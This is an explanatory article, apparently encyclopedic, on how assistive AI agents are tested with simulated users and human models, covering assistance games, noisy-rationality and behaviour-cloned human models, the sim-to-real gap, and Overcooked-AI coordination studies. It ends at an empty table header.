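# Test Environments for Assistive and Collaborative AI Agents, and How Well They Match Real Use

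## What a test environment for an AI assistant contains and how it can mislead

An assistive agent is an AI system that acts alongside a person to advance that person's goal. Examples include a robot that fetches pans while someone cooks and a chat program that rebooks a customer's flight. Developers train and score most of these systems in test environments, which consist of a world with tasks in it, a human or a stand-in for one, and a scoring rule. The stand-in is usually a program because recruiting people for every test is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*.

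Any score from such an environment is also a prediction of how well the agent will do with real users, and that prediction can be wrong. Researchers call the error the *sim-to-real gap*, a term borrowed from robotics. It is the difference between a result in simulation and the matching result with real people or in the real world.

### The four parts

A company that wants to sell a kitchen robot to home cooks might test it in a simulated kitchen. Its engineers would have to supply a world with tasks, a goal for the cook, a program that plays the cook, and a score. Each of these can differ in its own way from what happens in a real kitchen.

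The simulated world has one pot, a dozen ingredients and ten recipes, and it leaves out wet floors and wandering toddlers. Such omissions are easier to notice than how much the task requires two parties. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, sorted test environments by how far team members depend on each other, how closely the task resembles the intended application, and how sophisticated the agents can be. They judged dependence likely the most important. Their scale runs from pooled work, where everyone does a separate job and the results are added up, through one-way hand-offs, to work where team members constantly respond to each other. If the robot makes dessert while the simulated cook makes soup, a high score doesn't show whether the two could share a chopping board. The paper offers no measure of resemblance to the intended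 application, only qualitative judgement.

In the simulation, the software picks the person's goal, a recipe, from a list and keeps it fixed until the plate is full. Real cooks have vague goals, change their minds while cooking, and sometimes give up. Much current testing leaves out the possibility of giving up. For example, *τ*-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has a language model play the customer. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that this customer ends the conversation only when its assigned goal is satisfied, so it cannot lose interest and leave.

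The program that plays the cook is the *human model*, the general term for anything that stands in for a person's behaviour during training or testing. A language model that plays the person in a conversation is usually called a *simulated user*. The company's simulated cook might announce the whole menu at the start, walk the shortest path to the fridge and never get annoyed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with 451 real people on *τ*-bench and found that the simulated ones behaved much like this cook. They gave their information early and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake.

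A test environment also includes a way to score the assistant. Counting finished dishes per hour is easy and objective, but a cook may care more about whether the robot got in the way. *τ*-bench grades each attempt as a pass or a fail by checking the final state of a database, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that this grade was largely unrelated to how people rated the quality of service.

### The assistance game

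A standard piece of mathematics describes all four parts at once. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out under the name in their title; most later work says *assistance game*. It is a two-player game with a shared reward that depends on a goal only the human knows at the start. Its components are:

- a set of states $S$ (where the pots, people and ingredients are);
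- a set of actions for the human, $A^H$, and another for the assistant, $A^R$;
- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions;
- a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters $\theta$, each of which encodes one possible goal (tonight's dish, and how salty);
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which both players receive;
- a starting distribution $P_0(s, \theta)$ that both players know, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

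At the start, chance picks a state and a goal. The human sees $\theta$ and the assistant does not. At each step both act, both see what the other did, and both collect the same reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy $\pi_H$ can use $\theta$, whereas the assistant's policy $\pi_R$ can use only the history of states and actions so far. The quantity to maximise is the expected return,

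$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$. This is the average, over goals and chance, of the discounted rewards in an episode of $T$ steps. The size of $\Theta$ varies enormously. According to Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, earlier studies used around ten goals or fewer, while their own block-building game has more than $10^{400}$.

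Because the human and the assistant share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, even though the rules don't specify either behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and each staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

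Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person slightly prefers staples. If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that began with all values of $\theta$ equally likely, and that assumes people act as if alone, can infer only that $\theta$ is below a half. Its average estimate becomes 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she had instead made one of each, worth 1.00, the same robot would have put $\theta$ at exactly a half and made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on her own items and gained 4.1 on the robot's. A person who understands the robot therefore has good reason not to behave like an expert working alone, and a test environment whose human model always behaves that way leaves this out.

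### Fixing the human model

Solving the whole game means finding the best pair of policies, one for each player. Developers control only the assistant, so they usually choose a human model, freeze it, and look for the assistant policy that maximises $J$ when paired with it. That policy is a *best response* to the model.

Freezing $\pi_H$ removes the second player from the mathematics. From the assistant's side, the simulated person becomes one more source of chance in the world, like a die or a sticky drawer. Given the goal, the probability of the next state depends on the assistant's own action alone:

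$$P(s' \mid s, a^R, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R).$$

This leaves one decision-maker, the assistant, in a world that changes with fixed probabilities. The only thing it cannot see is the value of $\theta$. This is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a well-studied type of problem with general solution methods. The assistant keeps a probability for each goal and updates it by Bayes' rule after every human action. The new probability of $\theta$ is proportional to the old one times $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$.

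The human model therefore determines both what the simulated person does and what the assistant concludes from what it sees. In the simulator, these two uses agree perfectly because they rely on the same program. With a real person, only the assistant relies on the model, which may be wrong.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how badly that can go in a task with two possible goals. Their task uses toy blocks, but the same problem can arise in a kitchen. Say the cook wants either a salad, for which chopping tomatoes is the only sensible next step, or pasta, for which chopping tomatoes and boiling water are equally sensible. She chops tomatoes. An assistant that had given salad a 25% chance now gives it 40%, since the action has probability 1 under salad and one half under pasta. It still prepares for pasta because pasta remains more likely. Assuming the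 cook is more rational does not help, because the 40% figure already assumes she is perfectly rational. In the block task, if the person wants the shape that corresponds to the salad and the robot initially gives it less than a one-third chance, no move she makes can stop the robot from building the other shape.

Their remedy is an assistant that treats human actions as deliberate hints. It assumes, for example, that a cook who wanted pasta would have put the water on to make that clear. They acknowledge that earlier work questioned this approach because it may depend more on whether the user really means to give hints. They reply that such an assistant at least responds more to what the person does.

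Real people learn what a robot is good at and give it those jobs. A fixed human model $\pi_H$ that depends only on the state and the goal can't do this, because it chooses actions the same way whether the assistant is clumsy or skilled.

### Noisy rationality and behaviour cloning

Where does $\pi_H$ come from? There are two basic recipes. One derives behaviour from the goal, the other copies it from records.

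*Noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people usually pick good actions and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Let $Q(s, a; \theta)$ be the value of action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the total reward a person with goal $\theta$ can expect after taking it. Then

$$\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s, a'; \theta))}.$$

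$\beta$ sets how rational the simulated person is. At $\beta = 0$ they are equally likely to take any action, and as $\beta$ grows they choose the best one more consistently. If one route to the fridge is worth 10 and another 8, they take the better route 73% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and almost always at $\beta = 5$. The method is appealing largely because it needs no recordings of people.

The Boltzmann-rational model's weakness is that it treats errors as independent at each step, while people's errors tend to be habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes this its central objection. If a cook always takes the worse route, the model still assigns a 27% probability to her taking it on her twentieth trip, the same as on her first. The paper instead uses a probability distribution over whole policies, so that a quirk persists from one step to the next.

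*Human irrationality* (2021) used simulated people to measure the effect of the wrong assumption. One simulated person could look at most four steps ahead, so it went to a nearby reward and missed a distant one. A robot that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the nearby reward was at least about as good as the distant one. Across the study's environments, results differed between kinds of irrationality even when the robot knew which kind it faced, but assuming the wrong kind did much more damage. Another problem is that the formula counts actions. If the software lists nine interchangeable spots for a bowl as nine actions, "put the bowl down" becomes nine times as likely relative to everything else. Lazarski and Fisac merge equivalent actions to avoid this.

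Noisy rationality is still a defensible default. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inference which assumes people are perfectly optimal is not robust to any misspecification, while inference which assumes noisy rationality tolerates many kinds. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the noisy model is useful but argues that noise alone cannot account for all the ways people fall short of optimal choice.

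*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning of a policy that copies recorded human actions. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, applied it to Overcooked, a small cooking game in which two players make soup. They recorded pairs of people playing and trained a model that takes a description of the game state and returns a probability for each possible move. Training raises the probability of the moves the players made. This method requires no theory of what people want, and the model copies the players' bad habits along with their good ones.

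The clone is limited by its records, though. One mistake can put it in a situation that no recorded player reached, where its actions are close to arbitrary and may take it even further from the recorded play. Some of the Overcooked clones got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that forced a random move. The records also showed people playing with human partners, so they contained no evidence of how anyone treats a robot. A single clone of many people also blends their habits. If half the cooks always pass the stove on the left and half on the right, a clone without memory picks a side anew each time, while each real cook keeps to one side.

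### Acting like people and forecasting results

A human model can be good in two senses. *Behavioural fidelity* is how closely simulated people act like real ones. *Predictive fidelity* is how well scores or rankings in a test environment predict those from real use. Unless a model copies users perfectly, it can have one kind of fidelity without much of the other.

In Overcooked, a poor copy of human players was still useful. Carroll and colleagues report that their clone predicted real players much less well than it predicted a simulated one, yet agents trained with it tended to do better with real people than agents trained only with other AI agents. The same ordering had appeared in simulation, where it was clearer.

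A simulated user that behaves more like real users may not rank agents more accurately. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ran six simulated users on the same 351 real work sessions, in which people had asked agents for things like web apps and design files. They scored each simulator on how closely its behaviour matched that of the real users, and separately on how closely its ranking of nine agents matched the ranking by real users' satisfaction. The simulator with the most lifelike behaviour overall reached a rank agreement of 0.44 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. A less lifelike one reached 0.67. This result is suggestive at best, because the two simulators differed by only four of the 36 pairs of agents (26 and 30 ordered correctly, barring ties), and the "real" ranking came from a language model's labels of users' reactions.

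Its companion experiment is more convincing. The researchers deliberately spoiled a simulator in ten ways and checked which existing quality measures detected the changes. Telling the simulated user to be lenient toward one particular agent shifts the ranking directly, yet none of the three earlier evaluation suites they tested detected it. Cutting sessions short improved some behavioural measures, because the unspoiled simulator talked more than real users do and quitting too early made it seem more human. An unspoiled simulator could also fail to tell good work from bad. It asked two agents for a channel package with a logo and a banner. One delivered image files and the other delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both "perfect".

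Findings like these favour judging a simulation by its effects, a position that *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) attributes to Li and Ji. But a simulator that reproduces known differences may also produce false ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of language models as substitutes for experimental participants, notes that, depending on the model, they produced significant results for up to 83% of effects that had not been significant in people. For an agent developer, a false difference would make one version of an agent look better than another when it isn't.

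### A correct score and a correct ranking

Predictive fidelity covers both scores and rankings. A developer deciding whether to release an assistant needs its score to be about right, while one choosing between two assistants only needs to know which is better. If simulation raises every agent's score by ten points, the scores are wrong but the ranking is still correct. Uneven errors can change the ranking, and there is evidence that they occur. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made an agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones.

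A simulator can rank two assistants in the wrong order just by misrepresenting how much users volunteer. In an invented example, assistant A never asks questions. It succeeds 90% of the time with users who volunteer everything it needs to know, and 30% of the time with others. Assistant B asks questions, and succeeds 80% of the time with the first group and 70% with the second. If 95% of simulated users volunteer everything but only 40% of real users do, A does better in the simulator (87% against 79.5%) and B does better in real use (74% against 54%).

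| | Users who volunteer everything | Other users | Simulated mix (95% volunteer) | Real mix (40% volunteer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A (never asks) | 90% | 30% | 87% | 54% |
| Assistant B (asks) | 80% | 70% | 79.5% | 74% |

A's simulator total is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30 = 87, and the other totals are calculated the same way. A scores 7.5 points higher than B in the simulator but 20 points lower in real use. B's simulator score is a decent forecast of its real-use score, off by 5.5 points, while A's is off by 33.

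Every simulated user here is an exact copy of some real user, and all four success rates in the left-hand columns are correct, but the simulator has the wrong proportion of forthcoming users. If *p* is that proportion, the two assistants' overall scores are 30 + 60*p* and 70 + 10*p*, which are equal when *p* is 80%. If the real share had been 85%, the simulator would have overstated both scores but still ranked the assistants correctly. If the simulator had used 60%, both scores would again have been wrong, but the ranking would have been correct. A developer who learned the true share from some real sessions could fix the result by reweighting the two columns, which is the simplest form of statistical correction. Without that knowledge, the developer ships A. Worse, an agent trained against the talkative simulator will become something like A, because asking questions rarely improves the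 result there.

### How small errors add up over an episode

The proportions in that example were badly off. If the human model is instead nearly right at every step, how far can whole episodes drift from real ones?

Total variation distance measures how much two probability distributions differ: it is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event, 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the model's distribution over next actions lies within *e* of the person's. Two distributions that close can share their random draws so that the resulting actions coincide with probability at least 1 − *e*. Run the two episodes side by side with the same assistant, the same goal and the same luck in the world. As long as the actions have coincided, both episodes are in the same state, so the argument applies again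 at the next step. The chance that they coincide for all *T* steps is at least (1 − *e*)^*T*, and the distributions over whole episodes therefore differ by at most

$$1 - (1-e)^T.$$

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a paper on training methods, uses this reasoning to compare two policies of one agent. The reasoning also applies to a person and a model of that person, because everything else stays the same.

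With *e* = 0.02, the bound is 0.18 for an episode of 10 steps, roughly a short conversation. If the score runs from 0 to 1, the simulated average can be wrong by at most 0.18. The bound rises to 0.64 at 50 steps. At 400 steps, the length of an episode in the Overcooked study, it is 0.9997, which is uninformative because it covers almost the full range of the score.

This is a worst-case bound, so a large value does not prove a large gap. For example, a simulated cook might never tap the counter, while an otherwise identical real cook has a 2% chance of tapping it at each step. Over 400 steps the real cook will almost certainly tap at least once, so the two sets of episodes are nearly as different as total variation allows, even though every dinner comes out the same. If the real cook instead has a 2% chance at each step of dropping a pan and ruining the meal, the bound is the same, but the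 simulator predicts success where real use almost certainly ends in failure. Most human deviations presumably affect the outcome more than the tap and less than the dropped pan, and people often correct their own mistakes.

The value of *e* is also hard to determine. The argument depends on a limit that holds in every situation, including those that only a new assistant would create. Testing a cloned model against held-out recordings gives its average error in situations that people got into without that assistant. The model could average 2% error on those recordings and still have a much larger error when the robot does something no human partner would do.

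## Overcooked: a small kitchen game as a test of working with people

Overcooked is a commercial video game in which players run a restaurant kitchen together. In 2019 Carroll and colleagues built a simplified research version, Overcooked-AI, which became one of the most common test environments for agents that work with a partner. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use it to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Several teams have tested the same agents with both simulated partners and real people, so the two sets of results can be compared.

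### The kitchen and its rules

Two cooks share a small grid of floor squares, counters, pots, serving points, and dispensers that never run out of onions or dishes. At each timestep, each cook chooses one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay, or interact. A cook who interacts can pick up an onion, set one down on a counter, or drop one into a pot, depending on the square they face.

To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while it cooks, put the soup in a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The score is the total at the end of a fixed period, which was 400 timesteps in the 2019 study. A good pair of agents in an easy kitchen delivers about 13 soups, for 260 points.

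Both players see everything and know what to make. In the notation of the assistance game, $\Theta$ contains a single goal, so the agent only has to learn how its partner will pursue that goal, not what its partner wants.

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, or layouts, to make different parts of teamwork difficult:

- *Cramped Room* is a tight shared space in which players easily collide.
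- *Asymmetric Advantages* puts one player in a better position to fill the pots and the other in a better position to deliver, so the pair does best if each takes the job that suits their side.
- *Coordination Ring* is a loop. Players have to travel between opposite corners without blocking each other, which is easier if both go around in the same direction.
- *Forced Coordination* makes it impossible for either player to serve a soup alone. Collisions are no longer a problem, but the players need a joint plan.
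- *Counter Circuit* rewards a trick that is easy to miss: passing onions across a central counter instead of carrying them around it.

### Why a partner's mistake costs more in a cooperative game

Carroll and colleagues meant the game to test a suspicion about self-play, which means training or testing an agent with copies of itself as partners. Self-play and similar methods had produced agents that performed impressively against human experts at Go and StarCraft, even though those agents had never played a human in training. The researchers argued that unfamiliar human behaviour did not make these agents fail because the games are competitive.

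In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Let $u(a,b)$ be the agent's payoff when it chooses $a$ and its opponent chooses $b$. A cautious agent picks the action $a^*$ with the best worst case, which guarantees it

$$v = \max_a \min_b u(a,b).$$

Whatever the opponent does, the agent gets at least the value it planned for, $u(a^*,b) \ge v$, and an opponent's mistake can only raise the result. When the two players share a payoff, an agent that assumes a perfect partner plans for $\max_{a,b} u(a,b)$ instead. This is the highest possible payoff, so any costly mistake by the partner leaves the agent with less than it planned for.

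Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the agent makes a move that should earn it 3, but its opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8, but its partner takes the wrong branch and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

The same thing can happen in the kitchen. Suppose a person is standing near a finished soup and a stack of dishes, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Given the layout, the best plan is for the person to turn back for an onion and for the agent to serve the soup. Most people would grab a dish instead. An agent that expects the person to follow this plan also goes for a dish, so neither of them fetches the onion.

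Another risk of self-play is that agents trained together can settle on private codes. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, trained agents used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, a convention no human would guess. Some AI agents had done well in teams with people in other video games, but Carroll and colleagues thought the agents' individual skill might explain that.

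### The 2019 experiment

The researchers recruited people online to play in pairs. They discarded games that ended early or scored lower than roughly what one person could score alone. This left 12 to 17 games per layout, about 16 on average, each about 1,200 timesteps long. The filter made the data cleaner but removed the weakest players, who are arguably the people an assistant should help most.

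They then split each layout's games randomly into two halves and trained a behaviour-cloned human model on each half, so each clone learned from only about eight games. They used one clone in training and kept the other, the human proxy, for testing. The team trained five versions of each and selected by hand a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training clone, because real people usually outperform clones trained on their play.

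Besides getting stuck, the clones varied in quality from layout to layout. On the first three layouts, most clones paired with copies of themselves scored about as well as an average person, but they did much worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

The researchers mainly compared three agents, the first of which trained by self-play. The second came from population-based training, in which a group of agents practise with each other and altered copies of the best regularly replace the worst. The third, the human-aware agent, began in self-play and gradually switched to the clone as its partner. For reference, the researchers also used the clone itself as an agent, and trained another agent directly with the proxy to see how well a player with perfect knowledge of its test partner could do.

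When paired with the human proxy, the self-play and population-trained agents scored far lower than when paired with themselves, and struggled even to match the simple clone. The human-aware agent did much better and came closer to the reference. A planning experiment, feasible on only two layouts, was less encouraging. A planner using the exact proxy as its model played well, but one using the training clone got stuck in loops when paired with the proxy, even though both clones came from the same pool of players and the same training procedure.

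In the user study, 60 people each played all five layouts with one of the three agents. The human-aware agent scored highest on three layouts and roughly tied with the best alternative on the other two. When the results were pooled across layouts, its advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant but smaller than with the proxy.

Carroll and colleagues suspect the advantage shrank because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always carried soup to the serving point by the same route, even when someone stood in the way. Real players noticed and moved. The proxy could not learn to do this, so inflexible agents scored worse with it than with people. The human-aware agent also trained with a clone that resembled the proxy more than it resembled real people, which would have raised its scores in simulation. The researchers attribute the human-aware agent's weaker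 results on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to the poor clones for those layouts.

They also considered whether the whole result might be due to the clone's erratic behavior, which may have led the agent into a wider range of situations, rather than to its resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely, since population-based training should also make agents more robust, but agents trained that way had the same trouble. Still, they conceded that enough variety in training might recover most of the lost performance, and said they would like to train one agent on arbitrary kitchens. Later work pursued both ideas.

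### Testing agents on strangers of their own kind

Much of the later research tests agents with each other instead of with people. The usual aim is *zero-shot coordination*, which means working well from the start with a partner not seen in training. Researchers usually test this with *cross-play*, in which they train agents with the same method several times from different random starting points, then pair agents from separate runs. Each agent has trained with copies of itself, so an agent from another run is an unfamiliar partner.

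The drop from the self-play score to the cross-play score shows how much an agent depends on familiar partners. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) defends cross-play as an easier substitute for tests with people, arguing that if separate runs of one method cannot cooperate with each other, they are unlikely to cooperate with humans. But a high cross-play score does not show that agents will cooperate with people. If every run happened to learn to walk clockwise, the agents would score very well with each other but worse with a person who walked the other way.

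Gessler and colleagues investigated why agents that have not trained together fail in Overcooked. Training may have produced a poor player. A good player may play badly in a situation it has never seen. Or two good players may have learned incompatible conventions, as when one driver keeps left and the other keeps right. Only this last cause is a coordination problem in the strict sense.

The researchers had reason to suspect that unfamiliar situations caused problems for the agents. When they played alongside the agents released with the 2019 study, they could get them stuck by leaving plates on several counters, even in Cramped Room. The agents stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although every step of making the next soup was still possible.

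To measure the effect, the researchers trained ten agents by self-play, then had them all play each other and saved every tenth state from those games. Each agent continued training only with copies of itself, but its episodes began from randomly chosen saved states. The researchers repeated this for ten rounds and kept the total amount of training the same as in ordinary self-play. Different agents never trained together, so they could not develop a shared convention by practising.

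| Layout | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | Gap | With saved starting states: self-play / cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |

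(The gaps come from unrounded scores, so one differs by a point from the subtraction.)

Two layouts had almost no gap to begin with. On the other three, the gap fell from 61 to 8, from 104 to 44, and from 118 to 71. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failures are caused by poor *state coverage*, meaning too little variety in the situations met during training. They therefore consider Overcooked unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

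The evidence for this varies by layout. Better coverage removed 87% of the gap on Forced Coordination, 58% on Counter Circuit and 40% on Coordination Ring. The researchers describe the gap as nearly closed across all layouts, which is true of Forced Coordination but hard to reconcile with the remaining difference of 71 points, or three to four soups, on Coordination Ring.

The gap between self-play and cross-play scores understates the improvement because self-play scores also rose. Cross-play on Coordination Ring more than doubled, from 96 to 198, only 16 points below the original self-play score. No pair failed completely on that layout any more.

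The remaining 71 points could still reflect a real clash of conventions, which one would expect in Coordination Ring because it is the layout where players can go around either way. The saved states may also just have been too few, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The agents also had some advantage in the test, because the saved states came from games among the same ten agents that later served as test partners. Each agent had therefore practised in situations those partners create. Testing with an eleventh agent, whose games were not used for the saved states, would have been stricter.

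The experiment shows that a large gap between self-play and cross-play in Overcooked is weak evidence of clashing conventions. This is a good reason not to rely on the game alone to study how strangers settle on a convention, but a weaker reason to stop testing assistants with it. A kitchen robot that freezes when a plate is on the wrong counter fails its user whether or not clashing conventions are the cause.

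### The Button Game, hidden recipes and chance

Gessler and colleagues also built a tiny game, the *Button Game*, in which strangers fail even though they don't need to agree on anything beforehand. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons, which lights one of $2N$ numbered bulbs. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The pair wins 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

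Bob can always read the answer from the bulb, so he and Alice don't need to agree on anything beforehand. But when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play, the agents succeeded with their own partners and failed with others. Each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs that his own Alice tended to light. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

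To build a kitchen in which partners must coordinate, the team had to hide some information from the players. If both players see everything, each can work out a good joint plan from the current state, and they fail only if they choose plans that clash. But hiding information is not enough if the kitchen always starts the same way and involves no chance. A pair can then memorise a script, such as going left at step 1 and picking up an onion at step 2, and follow it without looking. Players need to look or communicate only if something varies from one episode to the next.

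OvercookedV2 therefore limits how far each player can see, adds more ingredients, and draws the recipe at random. A display shows the current recipe only to players close enough to see it. The new layouts come in three families. In *Grounded Coordination*, one player sees the recipe and the other cooks, and the informed player can give up points to press a button that reveals the recipe to both. *Test-Time Protocol Formation* has no button, but players get a signal after a correct delivery, so strangers have to work out a code as they play. *Demo Cook* has neither the button nor the signal, so the informed player can show what to cook only by starting to cook it.

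More varied starting states helped agents play with strangers, but not enough. On the simple Grounded Coordination layout, ordinary self-play agents averaged 154 points with themselves and −55 in cross-play, when paired with strangers (mistakes can lose points, so scores can be negative). Saved starting states raised the cross-play score only to −17. They helped most on the simple Demo Cook layout, where cross-play rose from 36 to 112, compared with 170 in self-play. None of the four methods the team tried closed the gap between self-play and cross-play.

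These tests paired AI agents with each other, so they don't show how well people would do with such agents. Demo Cook might be much easier for people, who often communicate through their actions.

Coordination is also harder when the partner can walk out of the agent's view. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, trained agents to estimate an unseen partner's location and likely next action. They tested the agents with 12 held-out simulated partners that had different behavioural preferences. On an open layout, the new agent scored 249, compared with 166 for the best alternative. On the hardest of the four layouts, it scored 25 against 24, a difference well within the margin of error. They also report that a test with people in Burrito-PO, a related game, supported their method.

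### Many kitchens instead of one

The other idea from 2019 was to train one agent on arbitrary kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a method they call cross-environment cooperation (CEC). Their software takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, scatters the pots, onions, plates and serving points, and rotates the result. It can generate up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ solvable layouts. An agent trains by self-play in these kitchens for 3 billion timesteps.

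Practising in new kitchens may help an agent work with new partners, even if it always practises with a copy of itself. The reasoning is that many conventions depend on the kitchen's layout. "I take the left pot, you take the right" is useless if the pots move every episode, so the agent should learn habits that work in any kitchen, such as getting out of a partner's way.

Two of the comparison methods train in a single kitchen. *Fictitious co-play* trains an agent with a population of self-play partners, including their earlier, less skilled versions. *E3T* pairs the agent with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random, and adds a component that predicts the partner's next action.

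Jha and colleagues tested these agents in 100 generated kitchens that none of them had seen. Fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero in every kitchen, while CEC still worked. The single-kitchen agents had apparently learned sequences of movements, such as walking to the third square and pressing "interact", and not how to make soup in a different layout. A good score in Counter Circuit, with a simulated partner or a real one, therefore did not show that an agent could work in other kitchens.

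CEC also achieved better cross-play than the single-kitchen methods on the five original layouts, even though those methods had trained on them and CEC had not. Extra training on one original layout improved CEC's cross-play in that kitchen but made it worse in the generated ones. However, the generator reuses the walls of the five original layouts, so an "unseen" kitchen is a new arrangement within a familiar floor plan.

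Zhang and colleagues found that training in many kitchens does not eliminate conventions. They placed separately trained CEC agents in the same corner of Coordination Ring, each holding an onion. Some tended to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. This makes it more plausible that part of the 71-point gap in Gessler and colleagues' experiment came from a real mismatch in direction between partners.

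Their own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), makes use of those differences. First they train several agents by self-play across random kitchens and keep early, middle and late versions of each. Then they train a final agent with these partners, again across random kitchens, and have it predict the next state of the game. To predict well, the agent has to take its partner's next move into account. When the researchers removed the prediction task, cross-play scores dropped.

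The final agent also seemed to form an estimate of its partner's skill. Using a classifier on the agent's internal activity, the researchers could predict better than chance whether a simulated partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. When they applied the same classifier to games with people, those it labelled "late-stage" reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the relationship was loose.

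### Do cross-play, human proxies and real people agree?

A developer choosing between such agents wants to know whether tests without human players would favor the same agent as tests with them. Jha and colleagues found the clearest disagreement. They recruited 80 people, half for Counter Circuit and half for Coordination Ring, the two layouts they considered hardest. Each person played rounds of 200 timesteps with the different agents.

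When paired with people, E3T delivered the most soup, and CEC came second, ahead of fictitious co-play and ordinary self-play. Cross-play had ranked CEC above E3T, which matched people's ratings of their partners but not these scores. Participants preferred the CEC agents when answering seven questions about things like adaptability, frustration and enjoyment, and the CEC agents also bumped into them least.

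The researchers suggest that an agent that adapts to its partner will also go along with a partner's bad plan, so the pair delivers fewer soups. Cross-play would hide this loss because it pairs each agent with others trained the same way. A CEC agent's partner is another CEC agent, which is also competent and accommodating.

The reversal should be read with caution. The cross-play averages cover five layouts, but the human scores cover only two. The significance tests that Jha and colleagues report with these scores compare CEC with weaker methods, not with E3T. Unlike the basic CEC agent, E3T had also trained in the kitchens where people played.

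In Zhang and colleagues' study, the evaluations agreed on the winner. CECP came first in cross-play, with human proxies and with 73 people. The participants also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way than the alternatives. However, the study didn't include E3T, the method on which the earlier evaluations had disagreed.

The study tested CECP with people in only two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. Each participant played in one of them, for one game of 200 timesteps with each of six agents. The study used its 100 held-out layouts only for tests between AI agents. Both kitchens were new to CECP, so the result does show transfer to unfamiliar kitchens with unfamiliar people, but it doesn't show how CECP does with people in a wide range of kitchens.

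The human proxies in this study are a weaker test than they sound because they represent few people. Zhang and colleagues cloned them from games that Carroll and colleagues had recorded in 2019. They reserved five games for the test proxies on most layouts and three on Forced Coordination, so the test proxy for that layout can represent at most six players.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, offer a second check. Their method penalises simulated partners for approaching certain states, such as a particular spot in the kitchen. The partners must then find other ways to make soup, and the agent learns to cope with all of them. Forty people each played 35 one-minute episodes, covering seven methods on all five layouts, without knowing which method controlled their partner.

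State blocking had the highest score on every layout with both human proxies and real people. It also had the best cross-play results, the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for smooth teamwork. This time the comparison included both E3T and CEC. The proxies again came from the 2019 recordings, but the human test was broader than the other two because it covered all five kitchens.

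| Study | First in cross-play | First with human proxies | Highest score with people | Best rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
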